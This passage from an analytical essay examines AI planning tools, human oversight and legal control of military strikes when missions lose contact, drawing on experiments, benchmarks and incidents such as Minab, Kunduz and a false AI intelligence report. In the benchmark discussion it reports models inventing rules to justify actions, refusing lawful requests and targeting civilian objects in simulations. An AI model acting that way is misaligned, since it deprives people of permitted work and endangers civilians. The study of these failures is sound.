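Colonel John Ohlund, the project's leader, says in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account of DASH 3, that the team observed no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. He gave several caveats in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026). The organisers deliberately put the human planners under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of new material to remember. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and adapted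 the spreadsheets beforehand. Generating options is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. The experiment did not fully include weather, so it was a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of sensor error that Claude described.

Even so, if 48 percent of people's options are workable, reviewers would have to catch about 97 percent of the unworkable ones for the approved options to match the best tool's unreviewed output. When the data are clean and time is short, the software may well be the safer planner.

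A workable plan can still have the wrong target. The experiments assessed whether aircraft, weapons, fuel and timing fit together, not whether a building was still a barracks. Planning software that received the Minab database entry could have produced a technically sound plan for hitting the school.

### What do language models leave out?

Language models do worse when the documents are incomplete and contradict each other. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before proposing solutions. Each model received ten to twelve invented documents about a crisis and wrote a brief. Another language model graded the briefs against 1,257 requirements that planning experts wrote across ten scenarios.

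The best model got 62 percent of the items right. In the main comparison of sixteen models, the briefs met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, but 33 percent of those that needed inference. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to notice because every sentence in a brief can be true while something essential is missing. The models were weakest at anticipating what the commander would need to know, meeting 31 percent of those requirements. A plan for a mission out of contact depends heavily on this foresight, since nobody can ask for the missing information later.

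Each brief also contained three to five wrong moves, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. This count is less certain than the count of omissions. When four military planners graded a small sample, the grading model found the most serious kind of wrong move about five times as often as a majority of the planners did, perhaps partly because these items were confusing to score. The benchmark has no briefs written by people, so it cannot show whether a human staff would have done better.

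Studies of legal and moral judgment also give reasons for caution. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark that uses military doctrine, finds that models are better at spotting relevant facts than at weighing competing values. Some invented rules to justify an action, while others refused lawful requests. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Those models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The wide spread still suggests the choice of model matters.

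### Can software catch what people miss?

People sometimes reject a computer's correct result. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Software also does not get tired, and it can compare every target with every available record. In Minab, a program with access to both the official database and the analyst's 2019 note could have reported the discrepancy between them.

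Suppose, again with invented numbers, that software screens 3,000 targets, of which 60 contain an error. If it flags 90 percent of the faulty targets and wrongly flags 10 percent of the sound ones, people have to examine 54 real errors and 294 false alarms. At ten minutes each, that takes 58 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 3,000 targets. This would be a large improvement if people examined the flagged targets. But about five out of six alarms would be false, which would tempt a hurried commander to bypass them. Reviewers might also assume that the unflagged targets were safe, although six of them would contain an error.

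MA-Bench gives some evidence that software can do this kind of checking. Its grading model agreed with the majority of the human planners on 78 percent of verdicts, and it agreed with individual planners about as closely as they agreed with one another. However, the model worked from a list of requirements that experts had written for each scenario. The software may never check whether a building is still military if nobody puts that question on the list.

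Summers argues that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should use AI to strengthen oversight as well as to speed up targeting. The checking software would need different information from the planning software, which is hard to ensure. If both read the same outdated entry, the checking software would approve a plan based on it.

### What would show a net gain?

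Speed and the share of workable options are not enough to show that AI makes planning safer. The total number of faulty plans that go out is

number of plans × share that are faulty × share of faults that reviewers miss

If software lets a staff approve ten times as many plans, the number of faulty plans approved will fall only if the fault rate drops to less than a tenth of what it was. A commander might reasonably accept more faulty plans in total if each strike were safer and the additional strikes were necessary. The results of a fair test should therefore include both the total number of faulty plans approved and the rate per approved plan.

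Such a test could plant known errors in realistic plans and randomly assign the plans to staffs working with or without software. Some of the errors should be outdated database entries, with the correct information available only in another office's files. The staffs would need to handle as many targets as they would expect on the first day of a war, and the organisers would have to count both the faulty plans that reviewers approved and the sound ones they rejected. DASH compared speed and quality but did not measure how many planted errors reviewers missed, and the West Point experiment measured responses to wrong advice but did not test complete plans.

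## What is lost when nobody can watch or correct the mission?

A faulty plan that gets past its reviewers may still do no harm if somebody watches the mission and calls it off in time. When a mission is out of contact, time, distance and ignorance separate the people who approved it from what it does. This gap between decision and consequence costs them four things:

- They cannot see that circumstances have changed since they made the plan.
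- They cannot cancel the mission.
- They may not learn what happened, so they may repeat the error.
- They may never feel the weight of the result.

People can lose the ability to watch a mission but keep the ability to intervene, or the reverse. If a weapon accepts an order to abort but sends back no pictures, people can still stop it if they learn of a mistake from another source. If it sends pictures but accepts no orders, they can only watch the mistake happen and perhaps learn from it.

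### Seeing a change and cancelling in time

The value of a last look before impact depends on how quickly the scene around the target changes. Suppose the street beside a target is empty when planners check it, and somebody arrives once every four hours on average. By the end of a two-hour flight, the chance that somebody has arrived is 39 percent (1 − e^(−0.5)). If an operator can look one minute before impact, the chance that somebody arrives after the look is 0.4 percent. But a camera shows only what is visible from outside, so it can reveal a crowd in a street but not who works in a building or what is in a ship's hold.

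Contact after launch can also make a plan more useful. *Innovative Development* describes how a test squadron learned to "trick" the Global Hawk into photographing targets that were not in its plan.

Cancelling a mission takes time as well as a communications link. Somebody has to notice the problem, check it, reach a person who can give the order, and send the order to the weapon. If the steps after noticing take ten minutes, people can cancel a two-hour cruise missile flight when they notice a mistake in the first 110 minutes, but they cannot stop a drone that is 20 seconds from its target.

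Some weapons send pictures until impact, which gives a pilot a brief chance to steer away from the wrong building. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an essay by a robotics professor who used to fly fighters for the US Navy, questions whether this gives pilots much control. Pilots at that moment are busy, stressed and often in danger. Drone crews are physically safe, but they still have to absorb a lot of information quickly. The essay concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they choose targets in advance. People may think most clearly at that stage, but planning errors also begin then.

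### Finding out what happened

People who learn that a strike went wrong can look for the cause before they use the same profile or database again. If they have a probability q of discovering any one failure, it takes an average of 1/q failures for them to discover one. With video of nearly every strike, q might be 0.9, and they would usually discover the first failure. If they discover only one failure in ten, it takes an average of ten.

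Missions out of contact can still leave evidence. After the strike on the school in Minab, investigators found weaknesses in the targeting process. Palantir, the company behind the Maven targeting system, then changed the software so that it would recheck its intelligence before making recommendations, according to Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. Neither the investigation nor the software change required a link to the missile. But the strike drew worldwide attention because it killed so many children. If the same kind of database error had sent a missile into an empty warehouse, probably nobody would have investigated.

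The evidence may also end up with the side that was attacked. After the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators had wreckage to study, while the Russian operators did not even have video. People who hear nothing after a launch may assume that the mission went well and use the same plan again.

### Do people who watch feel the weight of the result?

A common claim is that killing through a screen feels like a video game, so distance makes people careless. Another is that people who never see the result will care even less. Surveys of drone crews are relevant to the first claim but do not test the second.

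Many crew members are affected by what they see. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) surveyed 715 US Air Force drone personnel who had watched at least one traumatic event as it happened. About 6 percent, or 44 people, reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The risk was higher among those who had more often seen enemy forces kill bystanders or felt partly responsible for harm to bystanders. It was also higher among those who worked 51 or more hours a week, so the strikes were not the only source of strain.

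A newer Air Force study, *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026), looked at moral injury, which is lasting distress over events that violate a person's sense of right and wrong. Among about 375 respondents, those who had seen more combat remotely tended to report more moral injury. The link was strongest for events that involved non-combatants or a feeling of responsibility. These are correlations, and Colon Rivera and colleagues note that the people most affected may already have left the job.

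*The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found no clinical PTSD among 41 Israeli drone operators. The sample was small, all the participants had volunteered, and the Israeli military screens its operators heavily. Operators with more than three years in the job had about twice the average depression score of newer ones, although both averages were below the threshold for mild depression.

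*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, reports that crews who carry out strikes have more guilt and moral distress than crews who only watch. The review is inconsistent about how common PTSD is. It describes rates among drone operators as similar to or higher than those of some combat troops, but then cites a study of US Army operators that found a rate of 8.2 percent over two years, compared with 10 to 18 percent among deployed combat troops.

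These studies make it hard to argue that physical distance removes the distress of killing. But all of their participants worked with live video, and none of the studies compared them with people who launch a weapon and never see what it hits. The second group probably feels less distress, since distress was linked to what people saw and felt responsible for, but nobody has measured this.

Nor did any of these studies measure whether people who feel responsible for a decision make better ones. Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, authorised fire on what the platoon took to be enemy fighters. The shots wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he recalls his stomach dropping at the radio call and telling his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. That feeling came after the shots. It might make a commander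 more careful next time, but the earlier experiments on accountability give that idea only mixed support, and distress is a serious harm to the people who suffer it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

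*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account of CNN's four sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which seems to have made them look more reliable than they were. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were getting ready to board, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

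The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". "Entirely false" fits the other details, but "almost started a war" is one person's judgement, since nobody can know how China would have responded to a boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and Keating points out that it is unclear how the error was discovered.

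People corrected this planning error after the operation had begun, so it is good evidence for the value of being able to cancel a mission. It is weaker evidence for the value of watching one, because video of the ship would not have shown what was in its hold. The correction came from people who went back to the report, and contact helped because the forces could still stop while those people were checking. If the same report had led to the launch of a missile that nobody could recall, the check might have come too late.

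Contact with the mission did less to help people learn from errors. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. People had evidently discovered some of those earlier errors, but that did not prevent this one. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that some officers always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the source.

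### Stanislav Petrov's doubt

The best-known example of a person who doubted a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre in September 1983. The computer reported an American missile launch, and then several more. Petrov decided that the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. In later interviews he said his main reasons were that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the satellite warning.

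Petrov could not have stopped a Soviet counterattack once it had begun, because ballistic missiles cannot turn back. The case therefore illustrates the value of doubt before a launch but provides little evidence about supervision during a mission. Petrov was also partly protected from automation bias because he knew the warning system was new and had a second source to compare it with. Another officer might have trusted the computer, and we cannot tell from one good decision how often people in that position would make it.

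### Could a remote pilot have saved the Global Hawk?

A Global Hawk crashed on 29 March 1999 after receiving a signal that was not meant for it. The aircraft was flying over the China Lake range in California when it picked up a flight termination signal, the command used to end a test flight deliberately if an aircraft becomes dangerous. Staff at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada had sent the signal while testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights due the following month. They did not know that one of the aircraft was already in the air. It responded "exactly as designed", according to *Innovative Development*, and the crash destroyed an aircraft and payload worth about $45 million.

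The mistake lay in an assumption that people had made before the flight. Flight International reported that the Air Force required ranges to coordinate frequencies only within a single training area, and Nellis was in a different area from the range responsible for the flight. That rule suits aircraft that fly low. The distance at which an aircraft can receive a direct signal from the ground is, in nautical miles, about

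1.23 × √(height in feet)

An aircraft at 10,000 feet can receive signals from up to 123 nautical miles away. At 60,000 feet, roughly the Global Hawk's cruising height, the range is about 300 nautical miles, which covers six times the area.

The accident report found that the contractor had not followed the notification procedures for the flight. Other participants told the RAND researchers that the contractor had informed the right office, but that the person who normally handled frequency coordination was on leave that day.

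RAND notes that nobody, on board or on the ground, could disregard the signal. Operators could control the Global Hawk from a ground station during a mission, so the problem was probably a design that gave them no control over termination, rather than a missing link to the aircraft.

The aircraft might have been saved if it had been designed to tell its pilot about the signal and wait ten seconds for an objection. A call to the range could have confirmed that nobody there had ordered a termination, though perhaps not within ten seconds. If the pilot had not objected, the aircraft would still have crashed itself, because a termination system must work even when the normal link has failed. However, this design would also let a pilot wrongly veto a genuine termination order while the aircraft was heading for a town. Giving each aircraft its own termination code would have been a simpler protection,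 because the test at Nellis would then not have affected this one.

The Air Force responded to the loss by changing its frequency procedures and the way the Global Hawk's termination system worked. Investigators could trace the signal because the transmitter belonged to the Air Force and somebody knew when it had been on. They might never have found the source of a hostile signal.

### When people in contact made the mistake

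In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots had flown past to identify the helicopters by eye and mistook them for Iraqi Hinds. Technology and Society reports that someone on the radar aircraft supporting the fighters had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the deaths. The pilots could see the helicopters, could hold fire, and were in radio contact with an aircraft where someone had the information they needed.

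The Patriot air-defence system made two similar mistakes in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the Tornado had not answered an electronic request to identify itself. A British military inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for such missiles were generic rather than specific to the threat from Iraq, so this was partly a planning error in a target profile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it turned. Their battery also lacked its own full communications equipment, so they did not have the wider picture of the airspace.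 Ten days later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The intended target was a government building about 400 metres away that Taliban fighters had reportedly seized. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in the country, described the errors the following month. The crew had the right coordinates, but the gunship had moved away from its normal position, and the coordinates led its sensors to an open field. The crew so looked for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the gunship returned to its original position, its sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

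They also sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. Staff there had access to a no-strike list that included the hospital but did not notice the match. Hospital staff reached an American officer by telephone 12 minutes into the attack. By Campbell's account, headquarters took another 17 minutes to understand what was happening, and by then the gunship had stopped firing. The plan had the right coordinates, but people who could watch the target and talk to headquarters chose the wrong building instead.

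The incident Ramos describes shows that observers can agree and still be wrong. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were approaching, snipers with powerful scopes reported seeing them, and a machine-gun team confirmed the sighting. These reports may have been less independent than they appeared, because the intercepts gave everyone a reason to expect the enemy. Ramos opposes letting machines make such decisions in close combat, but thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped.

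### Which conditions make contact useful?

The successful and unsuccessful cases differ more in what people knew and did than in the quality of the communications link. Contact is useful when somebody has information from outside the faulty plan, enough time to consider it, the authority to stop the mission, and the willingness to doubt the plan.

| Case | Independent information | Time | Authority to stop | Doubt | Result |
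|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Officials re-examined the intelligence | Enough | Yes | Yes | Nobody boarded |
| Petrov, 1983 | Ground radar had not confirmed the launches | Minutes | Could withhold the warning | Yes | No warning of an attack |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Another person on the radar aircraft had it | Probably enough | Yes | Too little | 26 dead |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew lacked the wider air picture | About a minute | Yes | Too little | 2 dead |
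| Kunduz, 2015 | Headquarters had the no-strike list | A minute before the attack, then 29 minutes | Yes | Too late | 42 dead |

The cases cannot show how often contact works, because they became famous when something went badly wrong or very nearly did. There is seldom an inquiry when a pilot sees a bus near the target and flies home without firing, so the table probably makes contact look less useful than it is.

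All four conditions have to hold. Suppose that each holds 70 percent of the time when the ones before it do. These numbers are invented. People would then correct about 24 percent (0.7⁴) of the errors that reach them. If 0.6 percent of plans still contain a serious error after review, contact would prevent about 14 wrong strikes in 10,000 missions.

Contact with people after launch could also cause some strikes on the wrong target, as in Kunduz. With these numbers, contact would do more harm than good if people turned more than about one sound mission in 700 into such a strike. Commanders can reduce this risk by letting the people in contact with a weapon stop it but not choose a new target for it. A mistaken intervention would then usually stop a strike on the right building, and commanders could plan another one.

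## Does a decision made before launch count as human control?

When people cannot contact a mission after launch, they have to make all their decisions about it beforehand. Lawyers, soldiers and philosophers disagree about whether those decisions amount to control over what the weapon does later. The answer affects which weapons a state may lawfully use and whom it can hold responsible when a weapon kills the wrong people.

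*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise during it. Prior control gives people more time to think, but they know less about the situation the machine will face. The paper recommends using both, so that people settle as many moral questions as possible in advance and adjust the plan at the last minute. Once contact with the machine ends, people can no longer adjust the plan and must rely on what they settled in advance.

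### The wider loop

Roorda's account of NATO targeting, in the volume by Williams and Scharre, supports the view that human control before launch can be enough. If staff have already confirmed that the target is military and estimated the harm to civilians, the weapon does not have to repeat that work.

In 2015, two Dutch government advisory councils, one on international affairs and one on international law, defined meaningful human control broadly enough to include weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control*, described a "wider loop" in which people decide what characteristics a target must have and whether to deploy the weapon. The councils saw no gap in accountability as long as people made those decisions, and they advised against a moratorium. Their 2021 report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance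 of Regulation and Investment*, favoured binding international rules that would ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate partially autonomous ones. Such rules could still allow people to exercise control before launch, but the councils no longer thought existing law was enough.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American specialists in the law of war, argue in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that nothing in the law forbids autonomous weapons as such. Even if no person takes part in an engagement, people decided how to program the weapon and decided to launch it. A commander who sends a weapon to a place where it cannot tell soldiers from civilians breaks the law, as he would with any other unsuitable weapon.

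US policy reflects much the same view. Michael Horowitz's former Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), he explains that the US government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not have. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find an enemy aircraft and cannot be overruled after launch. Horowitz counts two human judgements, the same as for missiles in service today, because a commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has fired the missile.

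The comparison works well for a missile that flies for a minute or two through airspace that the operator has just looked at. It is weaker for a drone like the V2U, which can search for up to an hour. In the earlier example, somebody arrives on the street beside the target once every four hours on average. The chance that somebody has arrived since the operator last looked is 0.8 percent after two minutes and 22 percent after an hour. A person made a judgement in both cases, but that judgement is less likely to still be right after an hour.

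### Certifying the target and the weapon

Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, doubts in an essay in Technology and Society that people can exercise much control in the last seconds before impact. She proposes two layers of certification instead. People would first certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions it stays legitimate. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon can identify and engage such a target better than a person could in similar circumstances.

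Cummings judged in 2019 that the Tomahawk met the second standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, but that systems using machine learning to recognise moving targets did not. Engineers did not know how to predict when image recognition would fail. Cummings thinks that if a weapon proved clearly better than people, militaries would be obliged to use it.

Certifying the weapon would not prevent most of the errors in the earlier cases, because the Tomahawk worked properly and the target was wrong. Cummings acknowledges that people make mistakes in choosing targets and cites the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but adds that the line of accountability in such cases is quite clear. It was not especially clear in Belgrade, where the failure involved the CIA, diplomats and military reviewers. A certificate for a weapon that selects its own targets would also have to state where the weapon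 had proved better than people, because the same software can be right far more often in one area than in another.

### How much can people decide in advance?

According to van Diggelen and colleagues, a guided torpedo that hits the ship people chose is carrying out a moral decision those people have already made. They are less sure about a mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They see a spectrum between carrying out a decision and making one, with no clear boundary. A weapon's position on that spectrum depends on how much freedom it has to interpret its instructions.

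This test is useful, but it does not account for changes after launch that make a plan stale. A torpedo has no freedom to interpret its instructions, yet a hospital ship may have taken the target's place since the crew fired. In that case, the crew decided to sink a warship and never considered that another ship might take its place. People can control an outcome in advance only for situations they have thought about, even if the machine follows its instructions exactly.

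In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and assists people affected by conflict, agrees with Roorda and Schmitt that people must make the legal judgements, and that for an autonomous weapon they can only do so before activation. But it says the user must judge every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, taking into account changes the user could reasonably foresee.

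That is feasible only if few things can happen. The ICRC therefore wants states to limit the area, duration and number of strikes, to use these weapons only where there are no civilians, and to restrict them to objects that are military by nature. A tank remains a lawful target, but a civilian truck is one only while soldiers are using it, and a target profile cannot show when they stop. A propane tank at a gas station, like those the drone in Zaporizhzhia was searching for, is also normally civilian. The ICRC also wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

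The ICRC seems to mean something less strict than a literal duty to ensure that every possible strike is lawful, because it also writes of predicting effects with a reasonable degree of certainty. A literal duty would rule out any weapon with a false-alarm rate above zero. Neither the ICRC nor the law gives a percentage. A commander who knew that two-thirds of a weapon's selections would be wrong could hardly defend the launch. If one in ten would be wrong, the defence would depend largely on whether the trucks mistaken for targets were abandoned or occupied.

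According to the ICRC, militaries already keep most autonomous weapons away from civilians, and people supervise almost all of them in real time. Its proposals would therefore leave most current practice unchanged and would matter most for the newer drones that search for targets on land without a communications link.

### What does Article 57 require?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions an attacker must take. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the main precautions binding on every state as customary law. The precautions apply to any attack, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

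Most of the duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, and they must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under a separate clause, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

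"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Staff do not have to wait for perfect information, but in the ICRC's reading they must keep their information up to date until launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. A check that was correct when it was made can therefore become insufficient if staff do not update it. In Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. If so, it would be hard to argue that another check was impossible. They could argue that there was no time, but that is a weak excuse because their own side had largely chosen the campaign's timing.

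For a weapon that selects its own target, planners have to verify that anything fitting the target profile in the mission area during the mission will be a lawful target. The ICRC concludes that activating such a weapon without knowing which civilian objects might trigger it would be an indiscriminate attack. On this reading, a planner who never checked for such objects could break the law even if the weapon hit a tank.

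### If nobody is watching, to whom can a mistake become apparent?

The protocol does not specify who must cancel an attack. The ICRC's 1987 commentary says the duty applies to planners and, above all, to those who carry out the attack. The crew of the B-2 over Belgrade had that second role, but nobody has it once an older Tomahawk or a V2U is in the air.

One answer is that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack does not arise, because nothing becomes apparent to anyone after launch. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and no state reads Article 57 as a ban on artillery. Under the clause, people must act on the knowledge they have, but they are not guaranteed to have any. This answer fits Schmitt and Thurnher's argument that the lawfulness of an attack depends on what the commander knew, or should have known, when deciding to launch. It also makes verification more important.

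The opposing answer is that attackers should not be able to escape a duty by choosing a weapon that makes the duty impossible to perform. The ICRC cites the duty to cancel an attack as evidence that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. It adds that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a commander could have used a drone with a working link and a pilot who would have seen the children in the yard, the law may have required the commander to use it.

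The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different moments. The first is surely right after launch, since no law can oblige people to act on something they do not know and cannot change. The second is more convincing before launch, because Article 57 requires planners to consider civilian harm when choosing weapons, and being unable to stop a weapon makes such harm more likely. This matters little for a shell that lands within a minute, but a lot for a drone that searches a city for an hour. If jamming would defeat every weapon that has a communications link, the commander may have no better weapon to choose and must decide whether it is lawful to attack with one that no one can stop.

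Someone far from the weapon can also discover a mistake. Suppose an analyst finds, ten minutes after launch, that the target is a school. If the missile has a communications link, the staff must try to stop it, but without one the analyst can do nothing. The weapon's software might also detect a mismatch, and people can program it in advance to break off the attack when that happens. The ICRC does not accept that such a feature alone satisfies the duty to try to stop the attack.

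Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further, arguing that control over jammed drones behind enemy lines is an illusion because nobody can verify what they detected or attacked, even afterward. This is too strong as a general claim, since the crew that laid a CAPTOR minefield in deep water had a good idea of what the mines could hit, although it might never learn what they did hit. The claim is much more persuasive for a drone searching for the first warehouse it can find.

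### Can a machine leave nobody responsible?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, so it would seem unfair to blame either of them, and the machine itself cannot be blamed.

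Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who might be responsible. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make such choices. The commander did not choose the target, and blaming him would be unfair if the machine's choices were its own. Punishing the machine would mean nothing, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a war is just only if somebody can be responsible for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

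Critics have attacked several of these steps:

- Schmitt and Thurnher's argument implies that a commander who launches a weapon without being able to predict its effects is responsible for taking that risk.
- Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare weapons with engineered products such as bridges. If regulators set a reasonable limit on failures and the weapon stays within it, a wrongful death may be nobody's fault. If it exceeds the limit, the people who built, approved or used it are to blame.
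- Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes that states pay for serious violations by their autonomous weapons even when no individual is at fault. The United States paid compensation for the Belgrade embassy on the basis that the bombing was an accident.

The reply about risk works well when a commander knows that a weapon is unpredictable, but less well if the developer hid the problem or nobody had discovered it. Crootof's proposal gives victims some remedy even in those cases, but it does not identify anyone who did wrong, which is what Sparrow was asking for.

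Planning errors mostly fall outside the original gap. When a missile flies to the wrong coordinates, the machine has done what people told it to do, and the mistake is theirs. But many people had a part in it. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an account that divides the path from going to war to a single attack into 24 stages, and refer to the "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is hard to attribute to any one person. They also warn against giving someone a moral decision without enough time or information to make it, because that person then takes the blame for a badly designed system. This could easily happen to an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds.

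Criminal law also leaves a narrower gap in accountability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so a commander is unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact. The rule is not completely settled, because the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough in the case of Stanislav Galić, the general who commanded the siege forces around Sarajevo. Ordinary cruise missiles raise the same problem, since a commander who fires one at a school he sincerely believes is a barracks does not intend to attack children.

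### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) define meaningful human control without specifying when people exercise it. Their two conditions for such control apply to the whole system of people and machines.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If those people want to hit soldiers and spare civilians, the system should act differently when soldiers leave and civilians arrive. Tracing requires at least one person who designed or used the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

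Two hypothetical cases show how a launch decision can meet some of the conditions without meeting all of them. In each, a commander launches a missile with no communications link on a two-hour flight to a building listed in the plan as a barracks. An hour before launch, the careful commander's staff confirmed from a recent photograph and a separate source that soldiers were there. Halfway through the flight, the soldiers leave and displaced families move in. The hurried commander relied on a ten-year-old database entry for a building that has been a clinic for six years, and dismissed a warning that the entry needed checking.

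| | Careful commander | Hurried commander |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify | Met | Broken |
| Duty to cancel | Nobody learned of the change | Nobody learned of the mistake |
| Tracking | Worked until launch, then failed | Failed before launch |
| Tracing | Met | Met |
| Moral responsibility | Owes an explanation, deserves little blame | Deserves serious blame |

The careful commander has no control over the outcome in the tracking sense, because the missile would have struck whoever was inside. But the commander clearly made the decision, and how much blame is fair depends on the forecast. If the unit moves once every ten days on average, the rate used earlier for a missile launcher, there is a 1.2 percent chance that it leaves in the three hours between the check and the impact. Over 80 hours the chance would be 28 percent, and it would be hard to call the same plan reasonable.

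The hurried commander would have broken the duty to verify even if the building had still been a barracks, though probably nobody would have found out. As in Minab, a link to the missile would hardly have helped. An international court might struggle to convict this commander because the intent was to hit soldiers, but a national military could punish the failure to verify.

Tracing fails in a different case, when a commander uses a learned target profile and nobody has explained when it goes wrong. The developers might understand the software but not where the commander means to use it. If nobody understands both, the responsibility gap reappears. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, calls users' functional understanding of a system a key part of meaningful control. Users can gain that understanding before launch, but tracking is much harder to secure in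 advance because it depends on facts that may change after launch.

### What does the Pentagon require?

Directive 3000.09 sets a looser standard. According to Horowitz, it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. It requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement over the use of force, which people can exercise before launch. Some autonomous weapons must pass two extra reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before use. Weapons that defend bases and ships do not need these reviews.

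The directive's testing rules come closest to addressing missions out of contact. Under the 2023 version, weapons should complete their engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. The 2012 version mentioned time but not area. If a weapon cannot meet these limits, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A weapon without a communications link cannot get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

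This rule would stop a drone that was still searching after its time had run out, or that had strayed into the next town. It is much less effective against planning errors, because testing a weapon can show whether it follows its instructions but not whether those instructions are based on true information.

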